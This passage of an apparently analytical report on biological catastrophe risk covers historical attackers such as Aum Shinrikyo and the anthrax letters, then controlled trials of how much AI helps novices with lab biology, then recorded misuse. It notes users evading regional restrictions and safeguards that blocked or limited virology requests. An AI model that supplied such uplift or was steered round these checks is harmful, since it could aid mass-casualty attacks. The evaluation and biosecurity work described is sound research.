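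| Ecoterrorists | Theodore Kaczynski; James Lee (2010) | Kaczynski's bombs killed three people. Lee took hostages at a television company, and police shot him dead. |
| Apocalyptic religious groups | Aum Shinrikyo; Islamic State; Heaven's Gate (1997) | Aum attacked the Tokyo subway. Islamic State fought for territory. In Heaven's Gate, 39 members killed themselves. |
| Rogue states | North Korea | No state has tried to cause extinction. Torres worries more about a permanent world tyranny. |

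The evidence that these people would have pressed the button is mostly conjecture. Torres thinks Lee probably would have if it had sterilized everyone, since he wanted people to stop having children. Sympathetic neighbors said Heemeyer went out of his way not to hurt anyone. The evidence is stronger for Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine shooters, who wrote in his journal that he wanted to kill mankind. The pair's largest bombs could have killed 488 people in the school cafeteria if they had worked. Harris is the kind of person Joy feared, someone who wanted to kill far more people than he could.

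Islamic State shows how hard it is to classify a group by its beliefs. *Agential Risks* lists it among movements that have advocated something close to killing everyone, because the group expected a final battle in Syria. Torres observes in the other article from the same year that weapons of total destruction would have interfered with the group's plan to rule the Middle East. The second reading fits the group's conduct better, since it collected taxes and governed cities.

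Torres found no notable group that combined suicide with a wish to kill everybody. In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman looked for groups with both the motive and the capability to destroy humanity, and also found none. But members of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual need not want extinction. Torres's *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023) separates four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. An attacker with only one of the first three aims could still cause a catastrophe.

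### Kemp's "agents of doom"

Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks it is a mistake to focus on lone maniacs. His former colleagues at CSER, the university's center for the study of existential risk, summarize his view as being that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from "secretive, unchecked" power. In *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, published in the Burlington Gazette, Kemp blames the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry, which he calls the "agents of doom", rather than human nature.

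Kemp describes who creates the danger, not who would use a technology to kill on purpose. An oil company that warms the climate isn't trying to destroy anything. His point still matters for misuse, because large organizations build the means that a hostile individual would need. These organizations are also much easier to find and regulate than 8,000 strangers. Torres has since proposed combining the two approaches.

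In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson gave a mathematical reason to take powerful actors seriously. In their model, a biological attacker must complete a chain of steps, and resources make each step easier. If there are ten steps, an amateur with a 50 percent chance at each will complete them all about once in a thousand tries, while an institution with a 90 percent chance at each will succeed 35 percent of the time. One such institution is as dangerous as about 360 amateurs if it is equally willing to attack. Few institutions are, so the most worrying case may be an insider who uses an institution's resources for an attack it does not intend.

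### Aum Shinrikyo

No private group has tested the premise as thoroughly as Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with money, trained scientists and about five years to work. It had roughly 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that a world war was coming, and the sect began its biological program in 1990, soon after all its candidates lost in a parliamentary election. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), the most detailed study of what went wrong.

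Danzig and colleagues call Aum Shinrikyo's biological program a failure. The sect repeatedly tried to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, and nobody is known to have died. Its chemical program was much more capable. In 1994, Aum released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto to try to kill judges hearing a case against it. Eight people eventually died. In March 1995, it released sarin in the Tokyo subway. Torres reports 12 dead and up to 5,000 sickened, though later counts of the dead are slightly higher.

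Part of the difference was skill. Aum had an able chemist, but the man in charge of biology lacked experience with the work he attempted. The sect's organization made this worse. Asahara's authority let his followers start expensive projects quickly, but it also kept favorites in their posts and meant that nobody judged their results honestly. Members continued despite accidents. Spreading an agent effectively was difficult in both programs.

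Aum's fear of the police disrupted its weapons program more than any police action did. The sect destroyed most of its sarin in January 1995, after a newspaper reported traces of it near the sect's compound. It then hurriedly made the batch for the subway attack, which it hoped would disrupt a raid it expected. A better-prepared attack might have killed many more people. Yet nobody stopped the group for more than five years after members murdered a lawyer, his wife and their baby in 1989, and the police began large raids only after the subway attack.

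Aum apparently wanted mass death but not extinction, though people often cite it as proof that some groups want to kill everyone. The religion scholar Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the attack and found that they expected to survive the coming war and rebuild the world. Aum's record supports Pinker's view that mass killing is difficult to carry out, but it counts against the hope that skilled people will recoil from mass murder or report their colleagues. Danzig and colleagues compare the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty.

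### Why governments struggled too

State bioweapons programs had similar problems to Aum's. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the book Clancy cites on tacit knowledge, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares Aum with state programs. Iraq's program ran for years and produced weapons that would probably have performed poorly, and South Africa's never produced a usable weapon for mass killing. Both had far more money and protection than any terrorist group.

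Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the knowledge needed for such weapons lies in teams rather than in documents or single experts. Team members have to work together for years, share their failures and pass on their skills. The secrecy that protects a program from discovery interferes with all of this. Managers keep groups apart so that no one knows too much, scientists can't consult outsiders, and political leaders demand results before the work is ready. Even the Soviet program, with tens of thousands of staff, suffered from these divisions.

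This is strong evidence against the idea that published knowledge is enough, and so against the simplest version of Joy's argument. It applies less well to a single attack, because an army needs weapons that soldiers can store, transport and rely on in war, whereas a terrorist might be satisfied with one successful release. The American and Soviet programs also eventually succeeded, so organization and time can overcome the barriers.

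### The anthrax letters

An attacker who already works in a successful research program doesn't have to build one. In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for two decades at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, carried out the attacks alone.

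The identification of Ivins as the anthrax attacker is an official finding that no court has tested, because he killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. A National Research Council committee reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from.

If the FBI is right, Ivins had both the will and the ability to carry out the attack, and the government supplied his training, laboratory and material. A panel of psychiatrists later found that he would have lost his security clearance if officials had known his medical history. Better screening might therefore have prevented the attack, and Bostrom suggests such screening for technologies that only specialists can use.

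The attacker's aim seems to have been limited, however. In the letters, the attacker announced that they contained anthrax or advised the reader to take medicine, which someone seeking as many deaths as possible would be unlikely to do. Investigators thought Ivins wanted to save his threatened vaccine project by creating fear. Someone with that motive is not an extreme individual in Joy's sense, and might have had no use for a weapon that killed millions.

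### Al-Qaeda and the effect of opportunity

Al-Qaeda came closer to combining an interest in mass killing with a serious search for the means. Osama bin Laden publicly called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, describes in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010) how the group recruited a Pakistani microbiologist and then a Malaysian with an American degree in biology, and set up a laboratory in Afghanistan. The American invasion in late 2001 ended the work there, which is not known to have produced a weapon. Most of this account comes from intelligence and captured documents rather than trials.

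Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, with hijacked airliners. An organization that can kill thousands by familiar methods has less reason to spend years on an unfamiliar one. Mowatt-Larssen reports that in 2003 al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, called off a chemical attack on the New York subway because he wanted "something better". If that is true, the group sometimes chose between options, so the absence of an attack doesn't always mean it was unable to carry one out.

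Zawahiri's interest in biological and chemical weapons came partly from warnings about them. In a 1999 memo, he wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only after its enemies repeatedly said how easy they were to make. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer he bought in Kabul and described it in *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (2004).

The number of past plotters may understate how many people would attempt mass killing if it became easy, because someone who thinks a plague is impossible to make has no reason to plan one. If it took only the press of a button, people could also act on impulse, whereas Aum Shinrikyo's weapons work required them to stay committed for years. On the other hand, many people who imagine destroying the world might hesitate if they really could. Almost nobody has faced that choice, so we can't tell from history which effect is larger.

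### The Palm Springs bombing

Recent cases at least show that the beliefs Torres worried about can lead to violence. On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion destroyed the building. It injured four people and killed only Bartkus (Baumgartner, 2025). According to an affidavit cited by the US Department of Justice, he was an anti-natalist, who thought nobody should be born without their consent, and a "pro-mortalist", who thought it best not to exist.

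OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) reports that Bartkus met Daniel Park in online anti-natalist forums. Prosecutors alleged that Park sent him large quantities of explosive ingredients. Park died in federal custody weeks after his arrest, as Straight Arrow News' *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody* reports, so that allegation never came to trial. Bartkus's relatives knew that the two men were "running experiments" in the family's garage but did not alert the authorities.

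Bartkus was suicidal and believed that people should not exist, so he came about as close to meeting Torres's two conditions as any recent attacker. He also evaded the kind of interception Pinker relies on. But he bombed a fertility clinic, which expressed his anti-natalism without making much difference to the number of people alive. He may have lacked the means for a larger attack, or he may have wanted a symbolic target. The public evidence doesn't establish which.

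### The ricin prosecutions

Several recent cases involve ricin, a poison that does not spread from person to person. They are evidence about people's willingness to seek a biological weapon, but none involves anything that could devastate civilization.

The most serious allegations come from India. In November 2025 police stopped a Hyderabad doctor at a toll plaza and found illegal weapons in his car. In May 2026 India's National Investigation Agency charged him and two other men with planning mass poisonings in public places for Islamic State. Rediff's *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor among 3 in ISIS bioterror conspiracy case* (2026) reports the agency's claims that the doctor had turned his home into a secret laboratory and that a foreign handler had promised to make him the group's leader in South Asia. These remain allegations, and IBTimes UK's *Doctor Charged in ISIS-Linked 'Bio-Terror'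 Plot To Carry Out Mass Poisoning* (2026) reported in September that the case was still before the courts, after a judge had refused bail.

If the claims are true, this man had a medical degree and the backing of a foreign organization, and police caught him before he hurt anyone. He would be a counterexample to the idea that professionals have too much to lose to attempt mass killing, though a medical degree does not provide training in weapons.

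A federal grand jury in Ohio indicted a 34-year-old man in the fall of 2026 for possessing ricin. Salley (2026), in *East Cleveland man convicted in 2012 bridge-bombing plot indicted on ricin charges*, mentions no target or plan. The new charges are unproved, but the man was convicted over a 2012 plot in which his group tried to blow up a highway bridge with fake explosives supplied by an undercover FBI employee. If a court convicts him again, his case will suggest that catching someone does not always end the wish to do harm. The US Department of Justice's *Akron Man Sentenced to Six Years in Prison for Possessing Ricin* records an older Ohio case, in which Jeff Boyd Levenderis was convicted at trial of possessing the toxin for use as a weapon.

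Far more people want to frighten others than to poison them. In November 2026 federal authorities charged an Oklahoma man with sending hundreds of letters containing white powder to public officials. The powders tested so far were yeast or flour, according to The Vindicator's *Man charged with mailing hundreds of letters containing powder to officials* (2026). An Ohio man has admitted sending 92 threatening communications to more than 30 officials and pleaded guilty to charges that included hoaxes, according to the US Department of Justice's *New Albany man pleads guilty to threatening more than 30 public officials*. Counting such threats as attempts at mass killing would greatly overestimate the number of people willing to kill on that scale.

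### How often attacks happen

Systematic counts are a better guide than famous cases. *Bioterrorism* (2022), by Derrick Tin and colleagues, uses the Global Terrorism Database, which records attacks worldwide, to count attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. It lists 33, which caused 9 deaths and 806 injuries. Most of the injuries came from a single incident in 1984, when followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made 751 people in Oregon ill to keep them from voting in a local election. The anthrax letters caused five of the nine deaths.

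Chemical attacks are more common but still rare, and attackers overwhelmingly prefer guns and bombs. Cynthia Santos and colleagues, in *Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents* (2019), counted just under 300 chemical attacks in the same database from 1970 to 2015, or about 0.2 percent of all terrorist incidents.

The database leaves out plots that never reached an attempt, so an arrest for possessing ricin would not appear, and it can miss failed attacks that nobody noticed. Only one of its 33 biological attacks took place in Japan, although Aum alone tried many times. The true number of attempts is therefore higher than 33, and the share that succeeded is lower than the database suggests.

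Each of the attacks killed fewer than a hundred people, but fifty years is a short time to observe a rare event. If attacks that kill at least a hundred people happen at a constant rate, fifty years without one rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 6 percent a year. At 6 percent a year, the chance of at least one in the next fifty years would be about 95 percent. The record is also compatible with a rate of zero.

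The danger of each attempt is also uncertain. If every biological attack had a 1 percent chance of killing hundreds of people, there would be a 72 percent chance that none of 33 attacks did so. With 330 attacks, that chance would fall below 4 percent. A reassuring record based on few attempts would therefore be little evidence of safety if AI or cheaper laboratories made attempts ten times as common.

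### Do expertise and murderous intent go together?

Pinker and Amodei expect people willing to commit mass killing to be less likely than others to have the skills for it. The cases partly support this. Harris wanted to kill mankind but could not make his bombs work, while the anthrax attacker had rare skills but apparently a limited aim.

Evidence about ordinary terrorism suggests the opposite. In *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (2009), the sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that graduates in science, engineering and medicine were strongly overrepresented in Islamist movements in the Muslim world. In the newer Western groups, only engineers were overrepresented. Zawahiri was a surgeon. Torres cites a similar finding that well-educated men who know technology are the largest group within the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmentalist movement.

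Organizations can also deliberately combine skill with the intention to kill. Aum recruited science graduates and then drew them into murder step by step, and al-Qaeda went looking for biologists. Neither group needed one person who began with both the skill and the intention. It is therefore a poor assumption that the two are independent in groups, even if skill and the wish to kill everyone rarely occur together in people who act alone.

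The record allows only a very rough estimate of how often specialists carry out deadly biological attacks. If there were 180,000 specialists, the number Sotos counted, throughout the 25 years since 2001, and Ivins was the only one to carry out such an attack, the rate was one attack per 4.5 million person-years. Because this estimate rests on a single event, its 95 percent range runs from about one attack per 180 million person-years to one per 800,000. Starting the count in the year of the attack exaggerates the rate, while including many people who never handle dangerous organisms understates it for those who do.

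If Sotos's higher figure for P, one in ten million a year, were right, attacks that end civilization would be nearly half as frequent as attacks by specialists that have killed anyone. That seems too high if motives stay as they are. His lower figure, one in a billion, fits the record easily, but so would much smaller figures.

### Old failures and new tools

Most of these people failed for reasons that technology might remove. In the ten-step example, a tool that raised an amateur's chance of success at each step from 50 to 70 percent would raise the chance of completing all ten from about one in 1,000 to one in 35. But if the tool helped with nine steps and left the tenth almost impossible, past failures would still be a good guide to future attempts.

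Better instructions might have corrected some of Aum's technical mistakes, and an adviser that did not fear Asahara might have told him that his biologist was failing. But instructions would not have prevented the accidents or the fear of a raid, and the members would still have had to do the physical work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence on teams predates today's AI, so it can't show how much of a team's knowledge software could replace. Measuring that requires giving people the tools and observing what they can do.

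## Controlled trials: does AI help untrained people do dangerous biology?

Researchers use uplift trials to measure how much AI helps people do tasks they lack the skill for. They randomly divide participants into two groups, give both the same task and let only one use AI. The other group can usually use the internet, because uplift means how much better people do with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have.

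These trials test the premise that dangerous capability will spread to untrained people. Much of the earlier evidence came from written tests. Luca Righetti notes in a post for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that in early 2025 one of OpenAI's models outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But answering questions about an experiment is different from doing it, and Righetti helped run a trial to find out how much that difference matters.

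### The Active Site trial

The trial took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, call it the largest and longest of its kind. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory work. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 of them also had the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught them how to do the work, and they could not ask other people for help.

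The participants attempted five tasks. Three formed the core workflow, a harmless imitation of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three.

| Task | Internet and AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
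| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

Every interval includes 1, so the results for each task are compatible with AI making no difference. Cell culture came closest to showing a clear benefit. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5 percent of those without it, and a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. However, there were several tasks and two ways of counting participants, so one favorable result is weaker evidence than it would be if it came from the only comparison made.

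AI seems to have helped people get started. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it suggests a modest benefit but doesn't establish one.

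Few people had expected the result. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core workflow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology, and that most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak.

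The trial practically rules out the predicted gap of 15 percentage points, since the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 10 points in favor of the internet group to 7 in favor of the AI group. But the forecasters also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, and that is still within the interval for the ratio. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and AI may have more than doubled a very low success rate without the trial detecting it.

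Only nine of the 153 novices, or one in 17, completed the core workflow. That rate shouldn't be used to estimate that about 470 of Bostrom's 8,000 willing people could make a dangerous virus. The trial provided a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, simplified some of the work and did not require participants to combine the tasks into a single project. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and supplies, do all the work as one project and then use the result, but could practice for longer than eight weeks.

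### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a paper by researchers from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reexamined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. It found that the models had often given wrong advice. The paper offers this as another explanation for the many failures, besides the obvious one that the novices lacked manual skill, which a chatbot can't provide.

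They concentrated on the cloning task, in which participants had to choose a workable plan before doing anything by hand. Participants could do this entirely on a computer, so AI should have been especially useful. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly but only 12 finished the task, which made physical skill look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people were following a workable plan on their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 percent, about twice the rate the original count implied.

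Sixty people in the AI group got far enough to order supplies. If all of them had followed a good plan and 41 percent had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who recognized a bad plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done with a good plan.

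Bad advice on this one task explains part of the failure to reach the forecast, but leaves a large part unexplained. Only 14 people in the AI group succeeded at virus production, a separate core task. Even if all 14 had also completed the other two core tasks, the success rate for the whole workflow would have been 18 percent, well below the predicted 27 percent.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle poorly worded questions much better than the older models did. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, but this is a prediction, because the researchers tested newer models on the old problems and did not put new novices in a laboratory.

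### Trials on a computer

Researchers find much larger effects on tasks that require no lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems, and those in the AI condition could consult several models and compare their answers. The research team came mainly from the AI company Scale AI and from SecureBio.

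AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The improvement is big, but people with AI still got more than four out of five problems wrong.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. On one virology test, novices with AI scored 28 percent, experts without AI scored 22 percent and novices without AI scored 5 percent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49 percent alone, while novices using them scored 25 percent, which means many novices failed to get or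 accept the models' best answers.

One exception was a long virology problem on which the AI group did no better than the others, scoring 53 percent to their 58. The researchers had given every participant the most important published paper for this problem, so part of AI's usual advantage may be that it finds the right source. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers had accidentally left out part of the problem's instructions.

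Active Site's participants used many of the same models, so better models can't explain why uplift was so much larger in computer-based tests. A more likely reason is that each correct answer on a test earns credit separately. In a laboratory, a person has to make many correct decisions in a row, notice which of the model's answers are wrong and carry out the work by hand.

A small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory produced a more favorable result for AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to carry out a routine, harmless procedure. Three of the five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would still appear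 about a quarter of the time. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, unlike in Active Site's trial, where the novices worked alone. After a second attempt, four people with AI had finished, compared with two or three without it (the paper gives inconsistent counts).

The most useful results from Los Alamos may be the observations of what went wrong. In preparatory sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features. Its instructions frequently included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The model used in the trial did not seem to have this problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

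### The Beam trial

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial that the AI company ran before releasing Beam, an open-weight model. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert graded the plans on 14 criteria.

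Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi user scored 56. Without this person, the Kimi group's average would have been about 1.1.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but its trial can't establish this because no group used only the internet. The trial compared one model with another, so it tested only whether releasing Beam would make matters worse than they already were. The company had a commercial interest in finding that it would not. The trial does provide further evidence that a model's knowledge doesn't automatically pass to its user. Beam scored 61 percent on a test about human pathogens, about twice the reference score for experts, yet nine of the ten people who used it to write a plan scored zero.

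An average is also a poor summary of danger when one success could be enough. Joy and Bostrom worry about outliers, so the score of 56 matters even though Reflection AI dismissed it as one. The person who got it might have been lucky, unusually capable or better at questioning the model. A larger trial could show how common such people are.

### How hard is tacit knowledge to acquire?

The laboratory trials have revived the argument over whether tacit knowledge protects against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for SecureBio in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term combines skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. Drawing on their team's laboratory experience, they estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. They estimate that learning to follow a whole procedure and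 recognize common failures takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years.

Jia and colleagues argue that inexperience is a weak defense against biological misuse because the simplest route requires only basic skills. They note that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer new biological systems. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most students have teachers and experienced colleagues, so we can't infer how quickly somebody could learn it in secret.

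*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, takes the more traditional view that non-experts' lack of tacit knowledge and experimental skill is still a significant barrier, even though AI makes biological information easier for them to obtain. Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia, who trained in a biology laboratory, makes a similar argument about the Los Alamos trial in *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026). He thinks a plausible description of an experiment can score well on a written test, but the experiment can fail in the laboratory if the description is even slightly wrong.

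Active Site's results support both sides, depending on the task. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one. This fits Jia and colleagues' view that basic skills are easy to acquire, as does the finding that bad advice explained some of the apparent lack of skill. Yet only about 6 percent of all participants completed the core workflow, which suggests that combining several skills is much harder than learning one.

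The participants also had only 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, which is about four weeks of full-time work. By Jia and colleagues' estimates, that is barely enough time to learn to carry out a whole procedure. The trial is therefore weak evidence about someone who practices for a year, as a determined attacker might. But more time does not guarantee success, as Aum's biological program showed.

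Active Site's participants also worked alone, so their results can't show whether AI could replace the experienced colleagues Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers essential, or help a group of beginners work together. AI might do either by tracking what each person has tried and why it failed. A group that distrusted its own members, as Aum did, might still hide the failures from the model.

### Novices or trained people?

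Some critics think trials with novices study the wrong people, since Aum's scientists and the anthrax suspect, Ivins, were not novices. People with training can already do much of the physical work, and they can ask better questions and recognize wrong answers. They may therefore benefit from a new model long before novices do. If governments wait until novices succeed in a trial, these more dangerous people may have had effective help for years.

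Hong and colleagues suspect that expertise affects how useful AI is, and suggest this may explain why trained researchers have collaborated successfully with AI while their own participants gained so little. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly notes that experts in neighboring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A good adviser might help someone who lacks only one or two pieces of a project succeed where they would otherwise fail.

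The case for worrying about novices rests on their numbers. Bostrom's figure of 8,000 willing people worldwide is about one person in a million. At that rate, the expected number among the 180,000 specialists Sotos counted is only 0.18. If AI raised everyone's chance of success by the same small amount, novices would account for nearly all the added danger. But if a novice's chance is practically zero with or without AI, even 8,000 of them add very little danger.

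Top experts, such as Ivins, may have little to gain from AI. People with a biology degree but no specialized training are more numerous than specialists and more capable than novices. At the 2022 rate, American institutions alone would produce about 2.6 million biology graduates in twenty years, and one in a million of them would be two or three people. Graduates without specialized training may benefit the most from an adviser that supplies what they lack, so a trial with them would be more informative than another trial with complete beginners.

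The existing trials give little idea of what a trial of experts would find. Active Site found no clear sign that earlier biology experience changed how much AI helped with cell culture, but it had excluded everyone with more than two weeks of relevant practice. Experts are also harder to compare because their skills differ so much. One solution is to have each expert perform two similar tasks, one with AI and one without. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with the ten participants who had no scientific background, switching them between the two conditions. In his METR post, Righetti says he wants researchers to start developing trials for experts now, although he expects them to be substantially harder to run.

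### Trials that age quickly

Companies release models faster than researchers can test them on people. Four new leading models came out during Active Site's trial, and Hong and colleagues did not publish the results until February 2026. Righetti points out that an AI company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. He proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether faster written tests are reliable. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, roughly as much as some leading biology tests, and he considers a shortage of skilled staff a greater obstacle than cost.

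His plan assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. The company cannot do this for an open-weight model such as Beam once people have downloaded it. A trial would have to come before release to be of much use, and people could still add tools afterward that make the model more helpful.

Newer tests examine abilities that could make the 2025 results out of date. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which a model must interpret raw data from routine experiments, which takes the kind of practical judgment that Active Site's participants needed. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much simulated laboratory work OpenAI's newest model can do on its own. If automated laboratories did the physical work, a novice's lack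 of manual skill would matter much less. But a simulation leaves out broken equipment and contaminated samples, so success in one would not prove that the model could run a real laboratory.

### What volunteers cannot reveal

Trials of this kind don't measure how many people would want to cause a catastrophe, or would keep trying for years, because the participants were volunteers doing harmless work. They also didn't have to hide what they were doing. A real attacker would have to obtain supplies without alarming anyone and might also have to get past an AI company's monitoring. Evasion of this kind is better studied through actual attempts at misuse.

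Rare successes are the hardest to study. Suppose one novice in 1,000 could make a dangerous agent without AI, and AI raised this to two in 1,000. A trial with 77 people in the AI group would have about an 86 percent chance of seeing no successes in that group. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need more than 23,000 people in each group. Yet among 8,000 people willing to attack, the same increase would raise the number of capable attackers from 8 to 16.

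## Observation of AI in use: attempted misuse and developers' limits

Police investigations, interviews with former fighters and AI companies' records of their users give some idea of who tries in earnest to misuse AI and what they want from it. The evidence is patchy because it covers only people someone noticed.

### Terrorists who use chatbots

*“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) is a review published in October by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague. In it, Thomas Renard and two colleagues counted at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, or about one every two months. They set aside propaganda, where extremists already use AI widely, and looked at how chatbots supported twelve violent plots. Their opening example is a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal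 in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police allege that the teenager may have used AI to plan it.

The count shows that plotters use chatbots, but not that chatbots make them more dangerous. Hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots everyday questions, so some plotters would use them even if they learned nothing they couldn't find with a search engine. The researchers also picked these plots because they involved AI, and without a matching count of plots that didn't, nobody can tell whether attempts are becoming more common as ability spreads. Chat records may also help police catch plotters, which would make plots involving AI overrepresented among the known ones.

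Better evidence that AI benefits those who misuse it comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province, according to the newsletter dexteringram. ICCT's summary of her findings says that the groups used chatbots to make their explosives more powerful and improve their tactics, and that jihadist organizations train their regional affiliates in AI. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes AI as part of Boko Haram's combat and daily operations.

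In one episode that dexteringram retells, fighters took a chatbot's advice on preparing a motorcycle assault. Mechanics modified the motorcycles, riders practiced until they stopped falling, and the group captured a military base. The advice was useful to an organization that already had mechanics, riders and time to train, all of which the novices in the laboratory trials lacked. The account relies on former members' recollections, and the fighters might have taken the base without the advice.

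None of this is close to mass destruction. A Hudson Institute analysis criticizes technological determinism in terrorism research, the assumption that any destructive tactic a new technology permits will transform terrorism. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, also expects no overnight transformation and thinks AI is more likely to make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier. Both views are plausible for ordinary terrorism, but neither addresses Bostrom's worry about a sudden discovery and a handful of people with much larger aims.

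### Five biology cases

The most detailed public account of worrying biological work with AI comes from Anthropic, which sells the models involved. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers activity on the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases concern research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions. The users were working scientists who had evaded its regional restrictions, and the company doesn't claim that any of them intended harm.

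| Research | Institution | What Anthropic's safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to alter the chikungunya virus so that it spreads more easily and evades immunity | Military research institute | Blocked the request |
| Experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | A credible research institution | Kept the work off the stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones |
| Grant application on how the virus family that includes smallpox evades immunity | State-associated disease laboratory | Allowed it |
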